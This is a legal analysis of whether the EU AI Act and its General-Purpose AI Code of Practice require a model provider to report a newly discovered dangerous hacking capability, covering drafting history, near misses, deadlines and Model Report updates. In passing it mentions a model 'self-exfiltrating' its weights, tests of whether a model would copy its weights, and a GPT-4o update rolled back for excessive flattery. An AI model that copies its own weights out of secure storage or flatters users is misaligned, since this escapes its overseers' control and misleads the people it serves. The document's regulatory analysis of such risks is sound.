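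The Council almost certainly removed potential harm from the definition deliberately. It rewrote the whole definition, adding malfunctions and an item on fundamental rights. In the same document, it also revised the ban on manipulative AI, which applies where a system "causes or is reasonably likely to cause" physical or psychological harm. The Council added "reasonably" to the Commission's "likely". Its negotiators were clearly thinking about how probable harm should have to be, and they decided differently for the two provisions.

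Parliament got wording about future harm into other definitions. The Council of the EU's table shows that the definitions of "risk" and "widespread infringement" came from Parliament's position, and both are in the final Act.

The drafts don't explain why the Council removed the words. Governments may have wanted to spare companies and authorities a large number of reports about harm that hadn't happened, but this is a guess.

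A more serious complication is that the negotiators settled this definition before they had agreed on any incident duty for models. In the Council's 2022 position, a separate title listed the obligations of providers of "general purpose AI systems", including post-market monitoring (Article 61) but not incident reporting (then Article 62). The Council was therefore thinking about high-risk systems such as recruitment software when it narrowed the definition.

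The table for the December meeting shows the same order of events. The row on serious incidents is marked "G" for green, which negotiators normally use for text they have provisionally agreed. The row defining "foundation models", an earlier term for roughly the same thing as general-purpose models, is marked "R" for red. The news agency Agence Europe reported that the negotiators resolved their dispute about these models during the first 22 hours of talks, which began on the afternoon of 6 December. Their solution included reporting serious incidents to the Commission. These documents don't show that the legislators considered dangerous capabilities of models and decided against having companies report them.

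It is also unclear whether the Commission's original 2021 wording would have covered the example. The isolated test could not itself have hurt anyone, and the capability that might hurt someone is not obviously an "incident". Under that wording, a cautious company would probably have filed a report, but it could have argued that it didn't need to.

### EU laws that do cover potential harm

The Commission probably took its 2021 formula from the Medical Devices Regulation of 2017, which defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly led, might have led or might lead" to a death, a serious deterioration in someone's health or a serious public health threat. If an infusion pump delivers the wrong dose, the manufacturer may have to report it even if a nurse notices in time and the patient is fine. The regulation's reporting deadlines also resemble those in Article 73 of the AI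 Act, with a normal maximum of 15 days and shorter periods for deaths and the gravest threats. These similarities make the absence of "might have led or might lead" from the AI Act's final definition more noticeable.

Another example is the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, which protects services such as energy, transport and drinking water. It defines an incident as an event that significantly disrupts an essential service or has the potential to do so, and operators have to notify the authorities in both cases, as Karathanasis mentions. The directive dates from 14 December 2022, eight days after the Council adopted its position on the AI Act. In that position, the Council defined "critical infrastructure" by referring to points (4) and (5) of the directive's second article. The definition of an incident is in point (3) of the same article, so the Council's drafters had wording for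 potential harm directly above the text they cited but didn't use it.

NIS2 has the same date, and its reporting duty covers incidents "capable of causing" severe disruption. But it defines an incident as an event that compromises data or services, so the compromise must already have happened, even if the severe disruption has not. The researchers in the example compromised only their own test environment.

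NIS2 also separately defines a "near miss" as an event that could have compromised data or services but didn't, either because someone prevented it or because it didn't happen. Organisations may report near misses but are not required to. This counts against the idea that a duty to report "incidents" in EU law normally includes near misses unless the law excludes them.

The best comparison for a capability discovery may be the Cyber Resilience Act of 2024, which covers software and connected devices. A vulnerability, like a dangerous ability, is a lasting property that may cause no harm for years. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report a vulnerability in their products only if attackers are actively exploiting it. They can report others voluntarily. Under this rule, the makers of the business software in the example would not have had to report its flaws, since nobody had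 exploited them outside the laboratory.

These laws don't all set the same threshold for reporting, and none of them governs AI models. Together they show that when EU legislators want a reporting duty to cover potential harm, they write that into the law, and that they sometimes choose a voluntary system instead. Article 3(49) includes neither potential harm nor a voluntary system.

### Incidents and hazards

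The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries that also sets standards for AI policy, has separate terms for actual and potential harm. In a May 2024 report, it defined an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of AI systems directly or indirectly leads to harm. When these "could plausibly lead" to an incident, the OECD calls the event or circumstance an AI hazard. Both terms have a "serious" version for graver harms, such as death.

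The researchers' discovery is fairly clearly a serious AI hazard in this sense. The word "circumstance" suits a lasting ability better than "incident" does, and someone with such a tool could plausibly attack a hospital. The ability becomes part of an incident only once its use hurts someone.

Karathanasis reports that the OECD based its working definition of an AI incident partly on the definition of a serious incident then under discussion for the AI Act. He concludes that the EU legislators chose to define a serious incident as a risk that has materialised, leaving out the situations the OECD calls serious hazards. The European Commission quotes the OECD's definition of an incident in a footnote to its draft guidance on Article 73.

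The OECD's report can't prove what the legislators meant, because it appeared after they had settled the text. It also isn't law, and the EU can use "incident" more broadly than the OECD does, as it did for critical infrastructure. The report is useful mainly because it shows how people who work on AI incidents use the words. They put a newly discovered ability that has hurt no one in a different category from incidents.

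### How much the deletion proves

The drafting history of Article 3(49) is better evidence than silence alone, which lawyers are right to distrust because legislators may not mention something for many reasons, including that they never thought of it. Here, the proposal included wording on harm that might have happened, one institution removed it, another voted to keep it, and the final text leaves it out. EU courts give some weight to such histories. In *Inuit Tapiriit Kanatami* (2013), the Court of Justice used the drafting history of the EU treaties to decide what "regulatory act" meant, and chose the narrower meaning.

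This drafting history nearly settles the question for high-risk AI systems. The negotiators had those systems in mind and had a text that covered potential harm, but they agreed on one that doesn't. A court that read potential harm back into the definition would give Parliament something it had failed to obtain in the negotiations.

The inference is somewhat weaker for models, because their reporting duty was added late, after the definition had been discussed. But by then the negotiators knew what "serious incident" meant, and they chose to reuse the term. They wrote new definitions for models, including "high-impact capabilities" and "systemic risk", and could have written another for incidents. They also left the definition unchanged in the 2026 Omnibus, but this is only slight further evidence, because they passed the Omnibus mainly to simplify and delay existing duties.

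The wording, recital 115 and the drafting history all favour the narrow reading. The drafting history would not rule out a wider reading if the wording and the recital supported one. Because the rules on models were added late, there is some doubt about what the legislators would have said about dangerous capabilities if asked, but what they enacted is much clearer. A company that declined to report a harmless discovery as a serious incident would very probably win that point in court.

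## Does the Code of Practice ask for more than the Act?

The company in the example has signed the Code, and a company can promise the AI Office more than Article 3(49) requires. It might therefore have to report the researchers' discovery under the Code, even though it could probably argue successfully that the Act doesn't require a report. The relevant part is Commitment 9, one of ten in the Safety and Security chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in full online.

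Commitment 9 requires signatories, in almost the same words as Article 55(1)(c), to keep track of, document and report relevant information about serious incidents without undue delay. It adds that they must put enough resources into this, given how severe the incident is and how large a part their model played in it. It also covers "the entire model lifecycle", which in the Code includes development before a model goes on the market. The Act is less clear about incidents at that stage, since its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research or prototyping. This difference could matter a lot to a company whose model misbehaves during training, but it doesn't affect the example, because the model had been on the market for six months.

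### How signatories learn about incidents

Measure 9.1 requires signatories to consider the Code's suggested methods for monitoring a model after release, which include user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, bug bounties (rewards for people who report flaws) and checks of known malware for patterns of use. Signatories must also review police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. Since outsiders will often notice an incident first, signatories must tell users, companies that build on the model and other third parties about any direct channels for reporting one.

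The researchers in the example would probably use such a channel, and the company's staff might come across their paper anyway. But signatories do all this to find information about serious incidents. Although they will also learn about dangerous capabilities, Measure 9.1 doesn't require them to pass that knowledge on.

The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) found no public framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, three months after the duty took effect. The companies may well have internal ones. OpenAI told the institute that it had incident protocols specific to AI safety, with escalation thresholds and staff on call, and that it could quickly roll back a model everywhere. It had rolled back GPT-4o within the previous year, after an update made the model too flattering. Under Article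 3(49), OpenAI would have had to report that flaw only if it had led to one of the listed harms.

### What a report has to contain

Measure 9.2 lists nine items that signatories must report to the best of their knowledge:

1. when the incident started and ended;
2. "the resulting harm and the victim or affected group";
3. the chain of events that led to it;
4. which model played a part;
5. what material exists on the model's part in it;
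6. what the signatory has done or plans to do;
7. what it recommends that the authorities do;
8. an analysis of the root cause, including the model's outputs, the inputs behind them and any safeguards that failed;
9. any patterns from monitoring after release that are probably connected to the incident.

The company in the example could give the dates of the test, describe the tools the researchers connected and the model's outputs, and tell the AI Office how it plans to respond. But it would have nothing to enter under item 2, because there was no harm and no victim.

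The Code lets signatories file a report with gaps, as long as they record that they do not yet have the missing information. For example, a company can report an attack on a hospital before it knows how many patients were harmed. But a company that writes "none" under harm isn't missing any information, and its report does not describe a serious incident.

The Glossary at the end of the chapter also implies that a serious incident involves harm. It treats an incident as resolved once the signatory has taken corrective measures to rectify the harm, "if possible", and to assess and mitigate related systemic risks. After a harmless discovery, a signatory could assess and mitigate those risks, but there would be no harm to rectify.

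The European Commission's reporting template of November 2025 doesn't change this. According to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025), the Commission meant it to make reports consistent and to help providers keep the Code's commitments. Digital Policy Alert notes that the template's fields match the information required under Commitment 9, and *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from the law firm act legal, lists the same nine items. Providers can also use the template to show that they comply with Article 55(1)(c) of the Act itself, so the form for reporting under the Act also presupposes a harm and a victim.

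The template apparently has no field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, though act legal would have expected one because reports come in stages. The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), the separate draft form for Article 73, has that field. It also includes a question about when the "manufacturer" became aware that an incident was reportable. The AI Act calls these companies providers, so the Commission's staff probably adapted a form for medical devices or some other product. A company that makes both a model and a high-risk system may have to use both forms. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* advises companies under both regimes to align their reporting processes where they can.

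### Deadlines and follow-up reports

The Act requires reports "without undue delay" and leaves it there. Measure 9.3 sets deadlines for an initial report, which contains items 1 to 7. They depend on what the model's involvement led to:

| Outcome | Listed in Article 3(49)? | Initial report due within |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Yes | 2 days |
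| Serious cybersecurity breach | No | 5 days |
| Death of a person | Yes | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | Yes | 15 days |

Article 73 sets the same deadlines of two, ten and 15 days for these harms, but it has no equivalent of the five-day deadline.

The reporting period starts on the day the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement, which may be long after the incident. In one variant of the example, someone uses the model to attack a hospital and a patient suffers serious harm. If the attack happens on 1 October 2026, the police might not tell the company until 20 October that the attacker used its model. The harm to the patient alone would give the company until 4 November to submit its initial report, but the attack is also a serious cybersecurity breach, so the report is due by 25 October.

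The company must send an updated report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. If it files its initial report on the last possible day, the first update is due by 22 November. If it resolves the incident on 10 January 2027, its final report, with all nine items, is due by 11 March. The deadlines for the initial report have an exception for "exceptional circumstances", which the Code doesn't explain. Signatories may include several similar incidents in one report if they meet the deadlines for the first incident.

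As under Article 73, signatories don't need proof that their model caused the outcome, but the outcome must already have occurred. If a company thinks someone is reasonably likely to use its model to attack a hospital, none of the four deadlines applies.

The Code's reference to a model's "involvement" also avoids an awkward feature of the Act. A signatory can work out its deadline from what its model contributed to the outcome, without deciding whether an AI system malfunctioned.

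### Records from before an incident

Measure 9.4 requires signatories to keep their documentation for at least five years from the day of the incident or the day they wrote the record, whichever is later. This wording implies that some records will be older than the incident.

In Recital 10 of the Code, signatories recognise that they need processes "to keep track of and document relevant information before serious incidents occur", because the information that explains an incident may be scattered or overwritten by the time a company hears of it. The omission of reporting here is probably deliberate, since Article 55(1)(c), Commitment 9 and the recital itself two sentences earlier all refer to tracking, documenting and reporting.

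Under the Code, signatories have to watch for warning signs and record them before anyone is hurt, but they don't have to report them at that stage. The Act left this unclear. The company in the example should record the researchers' message of 7 September 2026 and keep the record until at least 7 September 2031. After the attack on the hospital, the company would have to keep it until at least 1 October 2031.

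Recital 10 also states that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". This should make companies more willing to report doubtful cases. Act legal compares it to the GDPR, under which notifying the authorities of a data breach doesn't automatically lead to sanctions, but adds that whether the principle will hold is still unclear. That doubt is reasonable, because the recital only records what the signatories recognise, and a patient who sues the company could presumably still try to use the report as evidence.

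### A fifth kind of serious incident?

Under Article 3(49), a break-in to a computer system is a serious incident only if it leads to one of the four listed harms. Measure 9.3 lists a serious cybersecurity breach alongside those harms, as if it were a fifth. Its two examples are cyberattacks and the "(self-)exfiltration of model weights". Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run a copy of the model. The Glossary's definition of exfiltration covers cases where unauthorised people, or the model itself, access the weights or take them from secure storage.

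If a model copied its own weights to another server inside the company and staff deleted the copy an hour later, the Act alone would almost certainly not require a report, provided that nobody was hurt, no service stopped and no outsider saw the weights. But if the copying counts as a serious breach, Measure 9.3 of the Code seems to require the company to report it within five days.

The measure's wording supports this. Signatories will provide an initial report if their model's involvement led to a serious cybersecurity breach, with no further condition about harm. Act legal's summary likewise lists breaches alongside deaths and damaged infrastructure. The exfiltration example would also be nearly pointless if the breach had to cause a listed harm, since stolen weights rarely hurt anyone within days. Under Recital 9 of the Code, signatories should interpret all commitments in light of their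 objective, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risks. For that purpose, the AI Office surely needs to know when a model escapes its secure storage.

But Measure 9.3 may only be about timing. Its title is "Reporting timelines", and it belongs to a commitment on serious incidents. Signatories have to submit the information in Measure 9.2, all of which concerns "the serious incident". On this reading, a company first decides whether it has a serious incident under the Act and then looks up the deadline. The five-day category would still have a use, because it shortens the deadline for cyberattacks that do cause harm, as in the hospital example, where it made the report due ten days earlier.

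The Glossary favours the timing reading. Where the Code uses a term that Article 3 of the Act defines, such as "serious incident", the Act's definition applies and prevails over any competing interpretation. This rule counts against using the Code's purpose to add breaches to the definition. Recital 9 doesn't support adding them either, because it also gives Glossary terms their Glossary meaning, and the Glossary refers "serious incident" back to the Act.

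However, neither Article 3 nor the Glossary defines "serious cybersecurity breach". Someone could accept that a harmless breach is not a serious incident and still argue that signatories separately promised to report it. The Code is voluntary, so the drafters could ask for that without contradicting the Act.

The timing reading fits the text slightly better, but a signatory would be unwise to rely on it. Under Recital 9, signatories interpret the chapter in accordance with any guidance from the AI Office, which would have good reason to prefer the wider reading. If a signatory did not report a theft of model weights and its reading was then rejected, it would need another way to prove that it complies with the Act.

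None of this makes the researchers' discovery reportable, because they breached only their own defences. Even on the wide reading, the model has to have taken part in a breach, and showing that it *could* break in somewhere is not enough. The same goes for exfiltration. If testers use dummy files to find that a model would copy its weights when given the chance, the real weights have not been exfiltrated.

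The wide reading would matter more in the variant where someone attacks an online retailer, which restores its server the same day. The attack was probably not a serious incident under the Act, but a signatory that accepts the wide reading would have to report it within five days if the breach was "serious". The Code doesn't explain how serious a breach must be to qualify.

### What the Code does with near misses

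The Glossary defines a near miss as "a situation in which a serious incident could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". The Act doesn't contain this term, so the rule that the Act's definitions prevail applies only to the words "serious incident" within the definition. A near miss is therefore a situation that could have led to one of the harms in Article 3(49) but didn't. A company that calls the researchers' discovery a near miss accepts that it isn't a serious incident.

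The term "near miss" appears in four of the Code's measures, apart from the Glossary. Under Measure 1.3, a signatory has to reassess its Framework, the document that sets out how it manages systemic risks across its models, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the Framework is no longer adequate. A near miss can be such a ground if it is likely to indicate an unacceptable risk. Under Measure 2.1, signatories take information about near misses into account when they identify a model's risks. A near miss can also be a reason to update the Model Report under Measure 7.6.

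The fourth mention, in item 9 of Measure 9.2, is the only one within Commitment 9. It gives "individual or aggregate data on near misses" as an example of the patterns a signatory should report. But those patterns must have a probable connection to a serious incident, and the initial report doesn't have to include them. Suppose a company blocks 40 attempts to use its model against hospitals and misses the 41st. It would report the 40 as background to the 41st, possibly weeks after the initial report. If the company had blocked all 41, Commitment 9 wouldn't require it to report any of them.

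Measures 1.3 and 7.6 of the Code of Practice refer to "serious incidents and/or near misses". Measure 9.3, which requires a report by a certain date, does not mention near misses, and the omission appears deliberate.

One hint in the other direction is that Measure 2.1 refers to information about serious incidents and near misses "pursuant to Commitment 9", which suggests that signatories routinely collect data on near misses under that commitment. That fits the early tracking and documenting in recital 10, and it doesn't imply a duty to report each near miss.

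Signatories also have to consider near misses at other companies, because Measures 1.3 and 7.6 cover those involving "similar" models. If nobody has to disclose these near misses, signatories will probably struggle to learn of them. One possible source is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its members have signed an agreement to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern" that could cause large-scale harm to society. The last category largely overlaps with capability discoveries. However, the Future of Life Institute found the details of how companies use the agreement unclear, and the agreement is only between companies, so it doesn't provide the AI Office with any information.

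### The Code's earlier drafts

The Code went through three public drafts before the final version. The first appeared on 14 November 2024, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024). The second followed on 19 December and the third in March 2025.

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) covers incident reporting in Commitment 17, which opens with the full text of Article 55(1)(c). It ties its commitments on safety mitigations to point (b), the duty to assess and mitigate risks. So the draft follows the Act's division between risks and incidents, and presents incident reporting as a way to fulfil point (c).

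The second draft also encouraged signatories to reassess their Framework more often than every six months, for example after serious incidents in which their model had played a significant role. That rule didn't mention near misses. The final Measure 1.3 does, and it turns the encouragement into a commitment where the signatory has reasonable grounds to doubt its Framework. The drafters therefore gave near misses a larger role in how companies manage risk, but not a comparable role in reporting. One changed rule can't show why they treated the two differently, but it is consistent with the view that near misses are something for companies to learn from.

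The final Code also changed a rule that is closer to the example. Under Measure 16.2 of the second draft, signatories would have supported outside experts who test models after release, and included any report those experts submitted on the risks they found in their Model Reports, which go to the AI Office. The researchers' findings might well have reached the AI Office this way, without anyone having to call them an incident. The corresponding rule in Measure 7.4 of the final Code covers reports from external evaluators who took part in the company's formal model evaluations, and from external security reviews. It doesn't clearly cover researchers who contact a company on their own initiative.

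The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* presents the third draft's simpler structure as an improvement based on feedback. That draft had 16 commitments for providers of models with systemic risk, compared with ten in the final Code. The drafters dropped the second draft's numerical targets, such as using at least three forms of monitoring for 75% of the gravest risks. They wrote in the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead. By July 2025, this had led to the four precise deadlines in Measure 9.3, which all depend on something that has already happened.

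### Is the researchers' discovery a near miss?

On a narrow reading, a near miss requires a real chain of events that stopped before causing harm. For example, an attacker uses the model to get into a hospital's network, but an administrator disconnects the computers that run the intensive care unit just in time to prevent a patient's death. Most people use the term this way, and the definition in NIS2 is close to it.

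The researchers' test doesn't fit that reading, because their laboratory was isolated and the model could not have reached a hospital however badly the test went. The test would have fit if they had left an internet connection open by mistake and the model had started to probe a stranger's server.

On a wide reading, any situation in which harm was possible counts as a near miss. The Glossary refers to a "situation", which can last for months. The model had been on the market since March with an ability that its maker didn't know about, and any customer with the right tools could have used that ability against a hospital. On this view, the near miss lasted from March to September, and the researchers simply uncovered it.

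Some researchers define AI incidents more broadly than the Code does. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses "incidents" for events that caused or could have caused harm to individuals, property or the environment. This includes near misses, which the Code does not count as incidents. But even this definition requires an event, and a previously unknown ability that nobody has misused is hard to describe as one.

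A bigger problem with the wide reading is that it would make "near miss" mean little more than "risk". Every model with systemic risk could contribute to a serious incident, which is why the Act regulates such models. If the possibility of harm alone were enough for a near miss, every one of these models would be in one from the day of its release. Measures 1.3 and 7.6 of the Code also list changes in a model's capabilities separately from near misses. The separate entry would be largely redundant if a dangerous capability already counted as a near miss.

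The word "ultimately" supports the same conclusion, because it suggests that the danger has passed. In the example, the software's makers have fixed the flaws that the researchers found, but the model is still on the market and can presumably find others, so it is too early to say that a serious incident ultimately did not materialise.

The narrow reading is therefore better, and the discovery is probably not a near miss. The best argument for the wide reading rests on Recital 9, because "near miss" is the Code's own term and signatories should read the Code with its purpose in mind. An official at the AI Office could reasonably prefer the wide reading on that basis, but it would change little. The company would still not have to file an incident report, and under either reading it has reason to reassess the risks because it now knows more about what the model can do.

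The "near miss" label wouldn't matter much after a real attack either. Near misses are only one example of the patterns that belong in a full incident report, so the company would have to include the researchers' findings if its monitoring had picked them up and they were probably connected to the attack.

Some companies' own policies have come closer than Commitment 9 to a promise to report capabilities. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind's safety framework in November 2025 included an aim to share information with "appropriate government authorities" if a model reached a critical capability level and posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. Anthropic's policy at the time included a commitment to notify the US government if a model needed stronger protections than those of the company's second safety level. Both applied even if no one had been hurt.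 But Google DeepMind would judge for itself when sharing would help, and Anthropic's commitment was to the US government, so neither company had clearly committed to telling the EU's AI Office.

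## What does a provider owe, and by when, if the discovery is not an incident?

Even if the researchers' discovery isn't a serious incident, the company in the example still has to deal with it. As a signatory, it will very probably have to tell the AI Office. The classification mainly affects how soon the company must tell the Office and how much it can decide for itself.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) distinguish incidents from other events more clearly than the Code does. According to the guidelines, the AI Office reads Article 55(1)(c) as requiring providers to report serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure", including theft of the model's weights, in addition to the four harms in Article 3(49). A provider that did not report a theft of weights because it harmed no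 one would therefore be relying on the AI Office's reading of the Act being wrong, whether or not it had signed the Code.

The AI Office's reason is that such breaches may have implications for the duties to mitigate systemic risk and to secure the model. The guidelines add that, "apart from this", the AI Office counts only an incident or malfunctioning of a model that leads to one of the four harms. This excludes the researchers' discovery, even though a dangerous new ability also has implications for the duty to mitigate systemic risk.

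### The two timetables

If the discovery is not an incident, Measures 7.6 and 7.7 of the Code apply. A signatory has to update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the model's systemic risks "has been materially undermined", according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code. If the discovery were an incident, the Code's incident deadlines would run from 7 September 2026, when the company heard from the researchers.

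| | If the discovery were a serious incident | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duty | The company learns of its model's involvement | The company has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for acceptable risk is materially undermined |
| What the AI Office receives first | An initial incident report | An updated Model Report |
| Deadline | 9, 12, 17 or 22 September 2026, depending on the category | A "reasonable amount of time" to complete the update, then five business days after its confirmation |
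| What follows | Updates at least every four weeks, then a final report | Another Model Report within six months, unless an exception applies |
| If the company sees no reason to act | It risks breaching Article 55(1)(c) | The next scheduled update is due on 2 March 2027 |

The company largely controls when the five business days start, because an update is "confirmed" once it has received the approvals that the company's own governance procedures require. If a committee takes two months to approve the update, the company can still meet the deadline in Measure 7.7. Only the "reasonable amount of time" in Measure 7.6 limits the delay, and the Code doesn't say how long that is.

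The Code gives a rough idea of how long the work should take. The update must be based on a full assessment of the model's systemic risks, although the company can reuse any earlier parts that still hold. Under Appendix 3.4, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. If the company starts new tests on 8 September, 20 business days end on 5 October. If it also approves the update that day, it must give the AI Office access by 12 October. That is almost three weeks after the last incident deadline, and few companies would approve the update on the day the tests ended.

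Measure 7.7 also lets a signatory delay a Model Report or an update by up to 15 business days, in this example until early November, but only if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company sends an interim report without delay. The extension is meant to "facilitate the placing on the market of a model". The company's model has been on the market since March, so the extension probably doesn't apply to an update that only responds to the researchers' findings. Even where it does apply, the interim report must include the company's reasons for considering the risks acceptable, which is the part the AI Office would most want to read.

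The slower route, an updated Model Report, gives the AI Office more information. Unlike an initial incident report, it contains the relevant test results, sample inputs and outputs, a description of the safeguards and a new justification for keeping the model on the market. If it arrives in time, it is arguably the more useful document for a dangerous ability that nobody has misused.

### Who decides whether the case still holds

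The company is the first to judge its own justification. Under Measure 4.1, signatories define tiers of systemic risk based on what a model can do, and decide which tiers are acceptable. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies choose their own level of acceptable risk but must set the criteria in advance, so they can't adjust them to suit a particular release.

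Suppose the company's Model Report of 2 September accepted the cyber risk because the model could not find unknown flaws in business software. After the researchers' message, that justification no longer holds. The company's justification also fails if the company listed such an ability among the conditions that would invalidate it. Measure 7.2 requires the company to list those conditions when they are reasonably foreseeable.

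A company that wanted to avoid an update could argue that its safety margin already covered the new ability. Measure 4.1 requires a margin that allows for tests that miss some of what a model can do. The argument could be true if the researchers had found a slightly more efficient way of doing something the model could already do. It is hard to believe for an ability to break into widely used software, because automated vulnerability discovery is one of the Code's examples of the cyber risk that every signatory must assess.

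If the company decides that no update is necessary, it should write down why. Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep track of key decisions in their risk assessment and to show them to the AI Office on request. So the AI Office could examine the decision later, but only if it knew to ask about it.

### Capabilities that "have changed"

Measure 7.6 gives examples of grounds for an update, such as that the model's capabilities, propensities (its tendencies) or affordances (such as its access to tools) "have changed or will change materially". If the company hasn't altered the model since March, it could argue that only people's knowledge of the model has changed.

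The examples in the same sentence weaken that argument. They are further training, access to additional tools, and more computing power while the model is running, and the last two don't change the model's weights. The researchers connected tools that the company had never tested, so the model's affordances changed at least in their set-up. Once they publish, other users may well connect the same tools, and the company could then foresee that the affordances "will change" more widely.

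The gap would be wider if the researchers had needed no new tools and had got the same results from the company's ordinary chatbot with a cleverly worded prompt. The model, its tools and its computing power would be the same as on the day of its release, but the Glossary doesn't settle whether its capabilities would have changed. It defines elicitation as work to "systematically enhance" capabilities so that testers can measure their full range. "Enhance" suggests that a better prompt adds to what a model can do, while "measure" suggests that the ability was already there.

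Appendix 2.2 of the Code slightly favours the literal reading. It lets companies reduce some of their work on a model that is no riskier than one they have already assessed, provided there are no "known differences" in capabilities that would materially increase the risk. Measure 7.6 could have referred to known capabilities too, but it refers to capabilities that change.

This hardly matters for the duty to update, because a different ground in Measure 7.6 fits the discovery much better. It covers developments that undermine the "external validity" of a company's tests, meaning how well they indicate the model's behavior outside testing, and developments that "for other reasons" suggest that the risk assessment is "materially inaccurate". The company's assessment missed a serious ability, even if the researchers found it using only a clever prompt.

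The company would have a weak objection if it replied that "developments" means progress in the field, such as better testing methods, and that one team's finding is too small to count. The phrase "for other reasons" is open-ended, and the listed grounds are only examples of ways a justification can fail. The deadline for an update under Measure 7.6 also runs from when a signatory "becomes aware" of the grounds, for instance after "discovering them" during its continuous risk assessment. This covers a company that learns its model was more dangerous than it thought.

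### Could the company skip the update in March?

The wording causes more trouble in the rule on routine updates. Signatories don't have to provide the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances "have not changed" since the AI Office last received the report. On a literal reading, the company could argue in March 2027 that the model can do exactly what it could do on 2 September 2026, and that it therefore owes no update. The exception contains nothing equivalent to the ground on inaccurate assessments.

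The exception applies only to routine updates, however. If the discovery has materially undermined the company's justification, the company must update the Model Report even if the model's capabilities have not changed. The exception could keep the discovery out of the report indefinitely, but only if the company decides that its justification still holds and also reads "changed" literally.

The second decision would be hard to defend. Under Commitment 7, signatories have to keep the Model Report up to date, and the report must describe the model's capabilities. A description that leaves out a known ability to hack business software is out of date even if the model is the same. Given this requirement and the Code's purpose, the better reading is that a capability has "changed" when it differs materially from what the company last reported, but the drafters should have said so. The AI Office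 could remove the doubt, since the European Commission says in its FAQ that the Office may issue guidance on concepts in the Code.

Even without the exception, the date in March isn't guaranteed. If the company releases a much stronger model in December, the old one may no longer be among its most capable and so may not need a routine update, even if customers still use it.

Measure 1.3 could require the company to address the discovery sooner, because the duty to reassess the Framework also applies when a company has reason to doubt that it is following its Framework. Under Appendix 3.2, signatories must test a model with at least the skill of the people likely to misuse it and with the tools they expect users to connect. If the researchers used ordinary tools, the company may have a problem with its testing in general. Otherwise, it must reassess the Framework within 12 months of the release,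 which also means by 2 March 2027. The AI Office doesn't automatically receive the reassessment, but the company must give it access to any resulting update of the Framework within five business days of the update's confirmation.

### How outside findings reach the company

All these duties depend on the provider knowing about the capability. Measure 3.5 requires signatories to monitor a model after release, partly to find out whether its risks are still acceptable and whether its Model Report needs an update. They must gather information about the model's capabilities, and supporting independent research is one suggested method. Signatories use the results in the continuous risk assessment under Measure 1.2, and if the results are worrying enough, they must look more closely or carry out a full assessment.

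So the company can't ignore the researchers' message. Measure 3.5 requires "appropriate" monitoring, and a company that disregarded a credible report of a dangerous ability would hardly meet that requirement. The Code sets no deadline for answering.

The measure also requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent external evaluators free access to their most capable versions of the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Models that are no riskier than one the company has already assessed are exempt. External evaluators might have found the ability months earlier. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators for testing a model or publishing their findings, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules, such as not deliberately misusing confidential user data.

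Under one of those rules, the company's procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities can't delay publication of the findings for more than 30 business days after the company learns of them, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. If the researchers in the example are evaluators of this kind, they could normally publish after 19 October 2026. The AI Office might then read about the ability in their paper before it receives the updated Model Report. If the researchers contacted the company on their own initiative, it is less clear that the protection covers them.

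### If the risk is no longer acceptable

Measure 4.2 applies whether or not the discovery is an incident. A signatory may continue to develop, supply or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they aren't, or if it can reasonably foresee that they soon won't be, it must take appropriate measures before proceeding. These include restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model "as necessary", adding safeguards, and reassessing the risks.

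Read strictly, "before it proceeds" would require a company whose model is already on sale to stop supplying it on the day it concluded that the risk was unacceptable. The words "as necessary" leave room for milder steps, such as blocking the kind of tools the researchers used or limiting security work to vetted customers while the company tests a permanent fix. If those steps don't make the risk acceptable, the company has to withdraw the model.

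The company can probably release a safer version of the model before it finishes updating the Model Report. Measure 7.6 could be read to forbid this, because when a deliberate change to a model triggers an update of the report, the company must finish the update before releasing the change. But here the discovery triggered the update, and the new version is a response to the discovery.

Measure 4.2 doesn't require the company to tell the AI Office what it is doing. The company could restrict its model on 8 September and explain why in the updated Model Report weeks later.

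### Companies that have not signed the Code

A company that hasn't signed the Code has no Model Report to update. Article 55(1)(a) and (b) still apply to it, and according to the European Commission, it must continuously assess and mitigate systemic risks throughout the model's life, including after release. A non-signatory that received the researchers' message would therefore have to investigate and, if necessary, act. But neither (a) nor (b) requires it to tell the AI Office, let alone by a certain date.

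The classification probably decides whether a non-signatory has to report the discovery at all. A signatory has to report it either way, but gets some extra weeks if it is not an incident.

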